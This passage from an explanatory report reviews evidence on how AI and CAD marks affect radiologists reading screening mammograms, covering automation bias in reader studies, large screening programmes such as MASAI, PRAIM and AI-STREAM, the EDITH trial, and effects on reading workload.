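The marks carried scores, many of which may have been low. AuntMinnie shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall, and with AI only two did. The Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, which also used Lunit software, set its cut-off for a positive result at 40, so by that standard the software had rated this woman as normal. The reader study counts any visible mark on a healthy woman as an error, but a reader who sees a score of 35 may correctly take it as a sign that the spot is probably benign.

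Readers may also find false marks easy to reject. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers on mammograms from 220 women. They had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a person. But even with AI, the Nottingham readers recalled about six in ten of the healthy women whose tissue the software had marked, so Hall's article is too generous in concluding that they handled false marks well and maintained good specificity.

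A third possibility is that the readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second session. A higher threshold for recall could explain why they recalled fewer women with unmarked cancers and also fewer healthy women with marks. Under the bell-curve assumption behind d′, the rise in specificity from 21% to 39% corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.53 standard deviations. The same shift would lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, which is 20 of the 32 points the readers lost. The missing marks would then account for the other 12 points. These figures are only an illustration, because medians from ten readers and 14 cases are coarse.

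The session without AI always came first, so the shift could have come from the software or from rereading. The Swedish study had the same weakness, and its readers also shifted strongly towards calling women normal.

### How far the 2026 result carries

The Nottingham researchers call their work a pilot study. According to Hall, they acknowledge that they used one company's software, included few unmarked normal cases, and tested readers who had a lot of experience with screening but little with AI.

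The effect could be smaller in a clinic than in this test, because readers may take more care when they are responsible for a real woman. But clinical software is nearly always right when it marks nothing, so readers have good reason to trust it more each month, which could make the effect larger. The rarity of cancer in the clinic may also increase it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites laboratory work in which accurate CAD reduced the tendency to miss rare targets but inaccurate CAD increased the number of missed cancers.

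Even if the fall of 32 points is accurate, it applies only to cancers that the software leaves unmarked. If the software marks a share m of cancers, and readers lose L points of sensitivity on the unmarked ones, they break even when their gain on the marked ones is

gain = L × (1 − m) ÷ m

With L at 32 points, the gain they need depends heavily on how many cancers the software marks:

| | Cancers marked | Gain needed on marked cancers |
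|---|---|---|
| Transpara at 70% specificity | 97.4% | 0.9 points |
| Transpara at 80% specificity | 95.2% | 1.6 points |
| Transpara at 97% specificity | 80.8% | 7.6 points |
| Nottingham test set | 65% | 17.2 points |

If software marks nearly every cancer, even a small benefit on the marked ones is enough to outweigh the harm on those it misses. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, sensitivity rose by 5.5 percentage points across all 75 cancers, including any the software had missed, so the gains probably outweighed the losses. The software settings with the smallest losses also mark images from 20% to 30% of healthy women, which takes up readers' time. The Nottingham researchers want fewer missed cancers without more marks, which requires better software.

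### The British CAD experiments

Researchers at City University in London found a similar pattern more than 20 years earlier, with the ImageChecker. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and on average it made no difference to sensitivity or specificity. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues then gave 20 of those readers a new set of 60 cases, without telling them that the software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, to find out whether the cases were just difficult. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

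| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer unmarked, marks elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases does not explain the gap between the groups. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Even with those six excluded, readers with CAD recalled only 33% of the cancers that had no marks at all, compared with 54% for readers without CAD.

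Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including women whose cancers the software marked correctly. The difference for correctly marked cancers could be chance, but it may also mean that the group with CAD was less inclined to recall in general, since the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random. The gap was 25 points for cancers without any marks, compared with 9 for correctly marked cancers, so the missing marks probably caused part of the drop in recalls.

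Ten of the 20 readers who used CAD filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too early when they saw no marks. The researchers also had reason to believe that others had noticed an abnormality but reinterpreted it as harmless because the software had not marked it.

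*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the original trial and suggests why CAD had no effect on average. It grouped the readers by how well they told cancer from normal tissue without CAD, and the cancers by how many readers missed them. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 harder ones fell by 14.5 points. The software had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones, so the most skilled readers rarely had a correct prompt on the cancers where their skill mattered most.

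This was an exploratory analysis, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results. The six best readers may also have had a lucky session without CAD and then returned to normal. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this because readers' overall skill was only weakly related to their sensitivity, but six readers and 15 cancers are too few to settle the question.

### Wrong grades on purpose

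Other experiments have used suggested BI-RADS grades, which give the reader a complete answer and so put more pressure on their judgement than a mark does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with grades from an invented AI that was sometimes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

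| Readers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures include no baseline for reading without AI. Correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones. The difference between groups is more informative. When the AI was right, all three groups did about equally well, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct grade.

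Experience protected readers in that experiment, whereas in the CAD trial the most skilled readers lost the most. These results are compatible because experienced readers can more easily recognise a wrong grade, but when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, there is no grade to question. Experienced readers then lose more by relying on the software because they would have found more of these cancers themselves.

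AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which researchers deliberately shifted 30% of the AI's grades on 200 mammograms by one category. Radiologists followed the altered grade in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before deciding, and changed their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it afterwards. They might have picked the wrong grade anyway in some of the 65 cases.

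Adding a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the software's grade, cut both rates to about 17%. But the readings with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every case twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that heatmaps show where the software found something but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

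Another idea is to tell readers when the software is unsure. Gommers' group is working on this, and *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that shows readers how reliable the AI's interpretation is. When it was used, sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. In Dutch screening, 99.7% of negative results are already correct, so the test must have contained a far higher share of cancers than a clinic sees. Neither figure shows whether readers resisted the software when it was wrong.

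### Chest X-rays and pathology slides

Marks can lead radiologists to search more of an image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible lung nodules. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Where the box was correct, radiologists reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. They also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, whereas the radiologists in the Dutch study covered less of the breast.

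The extra time fits the formula for search and marks. Without boxes, these radiologists had median times of 4 to 10 seconds, so the boxes could save little search time. But the session with boxes always came first, when the radiologists were still getting used to the test, and that may have slowed them down.

The radiologists responded very differently to wrong prompts. The table shows how many cases each radiologist got right out of 12 in which the nodule had no box and out of 12 in which a box marked normal lung. The last column shows the median reading time on correctly marked cases.

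| Radiologist | Nodule with no box: without and with boxes | Box on normal lung: without and with boxes | Seconds with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (11 years' experience) | 7, 8 | 12, 11 | 14.6 |
| 2 (5 years) | 8, 2 | 7, 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 (1 year) | 5, 7 | 12, 10 | 13.2 |

The second radiologist read the images in about a third of the time the others took, covered the smallest part of the lungs, and agreed with the boxes far more often. This person seems to have done little more than check whether there was a box. The most junior of the three was much less affected, so how someone uses the software may matter more than their experience. Averaging the three radiologists' results would have hidden the problem.

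Time pressure may make automation bias more damaging without making it more common. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI, with half the images under a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it led to larger errors because experts relied more on the AI.

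### What a screening service can watch

Readers are unlikely to notice automation bias in themselves. Pesapane points out that people can feel tired but cannot feel that they are relying too much on software. He advises radiologists to notice when they are reading faster and to record each disagreement with the AI. A screening service can measure much of this itself if it stores the software's output for every examination as the reader saw it, along with the software version and threshold.

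The most direct evidence comes from interval cancers. Radiologists can check the woman's earlier mammogram to see whether the cancer was visible and whether the software marked it. If it was visible but unmarked, both the software and the reader missed it, whereas if it was marked, the reader dismissed a correct prompt. These cases are few and slow to accumulate. At the Dutch rate, a service that screens 50,000 women a year would have about 125 interval cancers from each year's women, and would need two years to collect them. If 14% to 35% count as missed, that leaves 18 to 44 cases to divide between marked and unmarked.

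Recalls among women whose images have no marks give an earlier warning. The number of cancers found in this group is a better guide than its recall rate, which may fall just because readers are raising fewer false alarms. Suppose the service finds 360 cancers a year, and the software would have left 10% of them, or 36, unmarked. If the readers' ability to find unmarked cancers fell as much as in Nottingham, the 36 would drop to about 20. A yearly count of 36 typically varies by about six through chance, so a fall to 20 would stand out within a year. A service needs a baseline for this comparison, which it can get by running the software for some months with the marks hidden from readers.

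A service that tracks only the share of its detected cancers that the software marked may draw the wrong conclusion. That share will rise towards 100% if the software gets better, but also if readers stop finding the cancers it misses.

Reading time on unmarked examinations is the fastest signal. If a reader's times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, about 570 unmarked examinations before and 570 after would be enough to detect a five-second change in the average. The service should follow each reader separately. Readers may be right to spend less time on low-scoring examinations. But if a reader's time on unmarked examinations keeps falling and they also find fewer cancers there, the service has good reason to test that reader on a set of known unmarked cancers.

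An update to the software or to the X-ray machine may alter how many examinations get marks, which would shift recall rates and reading times even if readers behaved as before. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of examinations representative of its own population. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a system performing well might overlook a change after an update. Running that test before readers start using a new version would show which cancers it no longer marks.

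## Results in working screening programmes

In most reader studies, the same people read the same images with and without AI marks. Screening programmes rarely introduce software this way, and many use it to drop the second reader for some women, then compare the cancers found under the old and new arrangements. This comparison isolates the effect of the marks only if the same number of people read each examination under both.

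### Early CAD in American clinics

American clinics adopted CAD before anyone knew how well it worked in routine screening. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, began paying more for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The annual cost passed $400 million.

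Two large cohort studies, from 2007 and 2015, used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammography records to cancer registries, so the researchers could count missed cancers as well as detected ones. The 2007 study compared seven facilities before and after they installed the ImageChecker. The 2015 study covered 323,973 women and compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

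| | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 | 91 | 87 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| of which DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

In the earlier study, CAD led to 31 more recalls but only 0.05 more cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms, and the biopsy rate rose by 20%. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The seven facilities had used CAD for just 18 months on average, so their radiologists may still have been learning. However, the later study still found no benefit after excluding each radiologist's first year of CAD use, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the poor results.

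In the later study, radiologists using CAD found significantly more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, but did not find more invasive cancer. Some cases of DCIS would never have become dangerous. Overall accuracy, measured by a partial area under the ROC curve, was significantly lower with CAD (0.84) than without it (0.88).

The later study also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This is weak evidence of harm, because they read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers and perhaps 30 misses, and nobody knows why they left CAD off for those women. The evidence that CAD brought no benefit is much stronger.

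Neither study assigned women to CAD at random. But in the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram whether or not the clinic uses CAD, so the CAD marks were the main difference.

### Why the test results did not carry over

The FDA approved the ImageChecker expecting it to point out cancers that radiologists had overlooked. It could do so in a test, but a radiologist in a clinic sees far more false marks for each correct one. Suppose that CAD marks 80% of cancers and places one false mark on the average examination. In a test set where half the women have cancer, 100 examinations produce 40 correct marks and 100 false ones. In screening, with five cancers per 1,000 women, 1,000 examinations produce four correct marks and about 1,000 false ones. A radiologist who sees 250 false marks for every correct one will probably learn to reject marks quickly, including some correct ones.

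The tests also controlled how radiologists used the marks, requiring them to finish their own search and record an opinion before the marks appeared. In a busy clinic, a radiologist who expects the marks can search less carefully, and the cohort records do not show how often this happened. City University's readers missed cancers when the ImageChecker left them unmarked, which suggests how such misses could offset a benefit on marked cancers in the average.

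### One reader with CAD against two without

CAD could still be useful if one radiologist with marks did as well as two without. Charlotte Radiology, a practice in North Carolina, double-read its screening mammograms until 2003 and then switched to one reader with CAD. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) gives the results for 231,221 mammograms:

| | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
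|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers, without CAD | 102 | 4.12 | 81.4% |
| Both readers, without CAD | 119 | 4.46 | 88.0% |
| One reader with CAD | 106 | 4.20 | 90.4% |

The single reader with CAD had the highest sensitivity but found fewer cancers than the two readers together. This is possible because, on these figures, fewer women had cancer in the CAD years (about 4.6 per 1,000) than in the double-reading years (about 5.1). The comparison with the first reader is also doubtful, because a reader who knows that a colleague will check the images may read less carefully than one who reads alone.

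The British CADET II trial, published in 2008, avoided comparing results from different years. For most of its 31,057 women, a pair of readers assessed the mammograms without CAD and a single reader assessed the same mammograms with it. Of 227 cancers, the pairs found 199 and the single readers found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

CADET II showed that one reader with CAD could nearly match two readers. It could not show how much the CAD marks contributed, because no group had a single reader without CAD. In the 99,013 double-read screens described earlier, the first reader found 88% of the cancers that the pair found. If the same held in CADET II, a single reader without CAD would have found about 176 cancers, 22 fewer than a reader with CAD. This estimate relies on a figure from another programme, and it is hard to reconcile with the American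 cohorts, where CAD added nothing.

### MASAI: sorting and marking together

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI software both to sort examinations and to mark suspicious findings, and compared this with standard double reading without AI.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. The trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), add two years of follow-up for 105,934 women. The counts below of cancers found at screening were calculated for this report from the sensitivity and the number of interval cancers.

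| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that a programme can remove almost half the readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it did not establish that AI reduces them.

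The statistical evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger, but the rise needs careful interpretation. Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78.4%, solely because readers found more cancers at screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many belong to each group.

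The trial also cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks. Removing a second reader would not by itself find more cancers, so something the software told the remaining readers must have helped. The marks may have drawn attention to overlooked tumours. A high risk score may also have made readers look harder or more willing to recall, even without a mark. Sorting also has an effect, because the small pile of high-scoring examinations contains far more cancers than an ordinary batch, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Separating these explanations would require another group whose readers got the same sorting and scores but no marks.

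Specificity was the same in both groups, so readers in the AI group were not simply recalling more healthy women. This is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but a programme that already has two readers for every woman and plans only to add AI marks can't assume the same gain.

### AI-STREAM: the same radiologist decides twice

*The AI-STREAM Study*, from South Korea, comes much closer to testing the effect of AI marks alone, because the software did not replace a reader or triage mammograms. Breast radiologists read the mammograms of 24,543 women in the national screening programme without AI, then re-read them with AI, and made the final decision each time.

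*Multicenter Mammography Study Shows Greater Than 10 Percent Increase* (Hall, 2025) reports a significantly higher detection rate with AI and no difference in recall rates. Lunit's *Why Single-Reader Screening Needs Different Evidence* (2026) gives the increase as 13.8%. Lunit makes the software, Insight MMG, which was also used in the Nottingham and Karolinska reader studies.

AI-STREAM improves on those studies because its radiologists were making decisions about real patients, and cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening. But, as is usual in sequential studies, nobody reread the images without the AI's marks, so some of the gain may come from looking a second time.

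The study can't show whether marks reduce interval cancers, because every woman had both readings, or whether they save time, because each radiologist read every examination twice. South Korea normally uses a single reader, so software has more missed cancers to catch there than in a country with double reading. Two-thirds of the women had dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see, so the gain may differ elsewhere.

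### PRAIM: prompts as a safety net

The German PRAIM study examined second-read prompts in routine screening, following 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every examination independently, and each could choose between ordinary viewing software and a viewer from the Berlin company Vara, which employed some of the authors. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used Vara's viewer.

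The viewer tagged the least suspicious 60% or so of examinations as "normal" in the reader's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" alert, which appeared only if the reader judged the examination unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area, and the reader could accept or reject the alert.

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations | Per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 152 |
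| Reader judged it unsuspicious, so the prompt appeared | 2,233 | 86 |
| Reader accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 41 |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 21 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 8 |

Readers accepted 48% of the prompts. About one in 11 prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher proportion than with early CAD. Of the women recalled after an accepted prompt, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

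The safety net can have added at most these 204 cancers, which are 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but that is probably too strong, because each woman had a second reader, who may have flagged some of the same examinations without any prompt. Of the 204, 61 (30%) were DCIS, compared with 20% of all cancers in the AI group.

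Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts marked a real cancer. Some of the women concerned may have been diagnosed with cancer since, and the researchers plan to check after two to three years. Until then, we cannot tell from the acceptance rate whether readers trusted the prompts too much or too little.

#### How far to trust the headline gain

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was much smaller (6.4 against 6.0), and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4).

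The adjustment matters so much because readers chose when to use the AI viewer. Some read all the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly for its better zoom. That left the control group with a higher proportion of suspicious examinations. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to comparisons in which the same readers often used both viewers. They also ran the analysis on a sham intervention, which should show no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain.

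Most of the adjusted gain was in DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Whether this helps the programme depends on how many of the extra DCIS cases would have become invasive.

#### Cancers among examinations tagged "normal"

PRAIM's data also allow a rough check for automation bias. The software assessed every examination, including those in the control group, but control readers used a viewer that did not show its output. This makes it possible to compare how many cancers readers found among "normal" examinations with and without the tag visible.

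| Examinations the software rated "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, the AI group's readers would have found about 36 cancers among these examinations instead of 20. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. Automation bias would produce such a shortfall, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. But readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, which does not fit the idea that the tag made them less careful. The groups were also not randomised. Even if the shortfall of 16 is real, it is much smaller than the 204 cancers found after safety-net prompts, though some of those might have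 been found anyway.

### Software as an extra or replacement reader

In other programmes, the software assesses the images separately, and readers see no marks on their first reading. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, compared AI plus one radiologist with two radiologists on the same women. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the pair that included AI found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* also reports fewer false positives. These results support replacing one reader with AI but provide no evidence about marks.

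The trial does show how people respond to a flag from software. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if AI had flagged their mammograms than if a radiologist had. This might mean that AI flags deserve more trust than they get, or it could result from radiologists' caution towards them. If a consensus meeting recalls only the women with the most convincing AI flags, those women will be more likely to have cancer. Finding out which explanation is right would require follow-up of the women whose AI flags the meeting dismissed.

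*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of AI as an additional reader in Hungary. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the software could then send a case to arbitration. This found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Because the ordinary reading was unchanged, the extra cancers came from the software's flags and the extra review they caused. This arrangement can only add cancers and recalls, because nothing in it overrules the original readers. The study is a useful test of flags raised after reading, but it does not test marks that are visible during reading.

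*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's programme adopted AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reader workload fell by 33.5%. Such a large fall in workload means that many women no longer had two readers, so the gain in detection, as in MASAI, reflects the combined effect of AI and the change in how screens were read.

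Two 2026 papers report tests of AI for triage and replacement that did not change anyone's care. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. If only high-scoring examinations had gone to a second reader, the programme could have cut reading volume by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 past NHS mammograms, followed by a trial run at 12 sites where it did not affect decisions. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the software's threshold. A programme that copies a threshold from another study may therefore get a different number of flags, much as CAD's test results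 failed to carry over to clinics.

### EDITH, the British trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is a randomised trial of AI in NHS breast screening. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that EDITH would test five AI products from that April. Recruitment began in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a budget of £10 million and nearly 700,000 women taking part over three years. Cambridgeshire was the first area to start, according to Zhang's Xinhua news report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). If the trial succeeds, some mammograms may need only one radiologist.

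ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, sets out three arms. Each clinic day at each of about 30 centres is randomly assigned to one of them:

- In the control arm, two NHS readers assess every examination without AI.
- In the replacement arm, one reader assesses the examination and the software then acts as the second reader.
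- In the triage arm, the software goes first. One person reads low-scoring examinations and two read high-scoring ones, and they can see the software's decision. Very high scores always go to arbitration.

People arbitrate disagreements in every arm of the trial. The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall, and the researchers will also count interval cancers over three years. They will look for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, the size of gain seen in MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. The trial has about 220,000 women per arm, enough to detect that gain, unlike most studies of screening software.

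EDITH should show much more clearly than any earlier study whether the NHS can safely replace or remove a second reader, but it will provide less evidence about prompts. In the replacement arm, the first reader sees no AI output, so any difference from the control arm comes from replacing a person with software. In the triage arm, readers see the AI's decision, but many women's examinations also have one fewer reader, so the two effects are mixed, as in MASAI. To isolate the effect of prompts, the trial would need a fourth arm in which two people read every examination with AI marks.

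The replacement arm can still show how arbiters respond when only the software suspects cancer. If the researchers report how often arbiters accept these flags and how many cancers are then found, readers could compare the figures with those from PRAIM's safety net and ScreenTrustCAD's consensus meetings. The researchers could also follow the women whose flags the arbiters rejected to learn how many cancers were dismissed.

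The same readers will probably work in all three arms, since each centre alternates between them by clinic day. Readers who get used to AI may read differently on days without it, which could shrink or widen the differences between arms. University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes a short start-up period at each centre, when two people read the images in the usual way but may take the AI's result into account. This is close to adding prompts to double reading. The stated purpose of the period is to check the set-up and let readers get used to the software, but it could also have been a small test of prompts if each centre had recorded decisions before and after readers saw the AI's result.

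The EDITH trial's secondary outcomes include workload and readers' "time on task". In research on vigilance, that phrase usually means how long someone has been working, so the trial may not report reading time per examination. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Which designs isolate the marks

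| Study | Did women lose a reader? | Did software sort the examinations? | Can it isolate the effect of marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cohort, 1998–2002 | No | No | Yes, but without randomisation |
| American cohort, 2003–2009 | No | No | Yes, but without randomisation |
| Charlotte Radiology | Yes | No | No |
| CADET II | Yes | No | No, because nobody read alone without CAD |
| MASAI | Yes, most women | Yes | No |
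| AI-STREAM | No | No | Yes, but together with a second look |
| PRAIM, overall result | No | Yes, by tagging some as "normal" | No |
| PRAIM, safety net | No | No | Partly: it counts cancers after prompts, but not those the other reader would have found |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Yes | No | No |
| Ng and colleagues, Hungary | No | No | Only for flags that appear after both readers have finished |
| Denmark | Yes, some women | Yes | No |
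| EDITH, replacement arm | Yes | No | No |
| EDITH, triage arm | Yes, some women | Yes | No |

The two American cohorts and AI-STREAM best isolate the effect of marks, but the cohorts tested obsolete software and AI-STREAM did not control for rereading. Together they suggest that marks from older software did not help and that newer ones probably do, at least for a radiologist who reads alone.

### Fewer readings or faster readings

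A programme's reading workload is the number of readings multiplied by the average time per reading, and software can reduce either. The 44% reduction in MASAI was in the number of readings. About 90% of the women in the AI group had one reader and the rest had two, so the programme needed about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. The 44% figure does not measure reading speed.

The two are easy to confuse because removing readings can make the average reading longer. In PRAIM, the software rated 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists using Vara's viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the others. The table applies these times to 1,000 examinations with one reader each. For comparison, the last row assumes that a prompt makes every reading 10% faster.

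| | Readings | Average seconds per reading | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads everything | 1,000 | 51 | 14.2 |
| Nobody reads the "normal" examinations | 433 | 67 | 8.1 |
| Radiologist reads everything 10% faster | 1,000 | 46 | 12.8 |

Skipping the "normal" examinations removes 57% of the readings but only 43% of the hours, because the skipped examinations are the quick ones. The average time per reading therefore rises by almost a third, even though total reading time falls. Judging the software by time per examination would wrongly suggest that it slows radiologists down, while counting readings would overestimate the hours saved.

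The evaluation of Google's software in the NHS simulated using it in place of the second reader. This removed half of the readings done before arbitration but cut reading time by only 32%. More disagreements going to arbitration could account for some of the difference.

Counts of readings leave out the time radiologists spend discussing difficult cases. In PRAIM, about 11% of women's cases went to a consensus conference with at least three radiologists, whether or not the readers used AI. If each discussion took one minute, conferences would take more than five hours of radiologists' time per 1,000 women screened, on top of about 28 hours for reading each woman's images twice.

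PRAIM is also the only one of these programmes with published reading times for examinations that triggered a prompt. The median was 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations that had neither a "normal" tag nor a safety-net alert. Part of that difference must be because the images were harder to read. Even if the prompts caused all 69 extra seconds, they would add only about one second to the average examination, because so few examinations triggered the safety net. In Tchou's 2010 study, reviewing the marks made by older software added 23 seconds to each examination.

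These results do not show that prompts make routine reading faster. PRAIM has no unaided reading times for comparison because Eisemann and colleagues could not time the control group. Radiologists spent less time on the "normal" examinations than on the rest, but they have always read clearly normal images more quickly.

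## Choosing when prompts appear and how many to show

A screening service that uses prompts has to choose when the marks appear and how many to show. The marks can appear as soon as the examination opens, after the reader has formed an opinion, or when the reader asks for them. The service controls the number of marks by setting a threshold, which is the lowest suspicion score that produces a mark.

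### What timing changes

A second-read prompt appears after the reader has searched the images, so it cannot influence that search. If readers have to record a decision before the marks appear, the service can also compare that decision with the software's separate result.

Prompts add reading time, and the proportional increase is largest for fast readers. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study by Khoo and colleagues in which CAD raised reading time from 25 to 45 seconds. This 20-second delay is close to the 23 seconds in Tchou's 2010 study, but it increased reading time by 80%, compared with 19% in Tchou's study. A safety net like PRAIM's avoids most of this delay because it rarely shows a mark.

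Concurrent prompts can shorten the search, especially in a tomosynthesis stack, but the reader no longer forms an opinion independently of the AI. In double reading, two readers who see the same marks may both look less carefully at unmarked areas and miss the same cancer, so the second reading may catch fewer cancers than it did without prompts.

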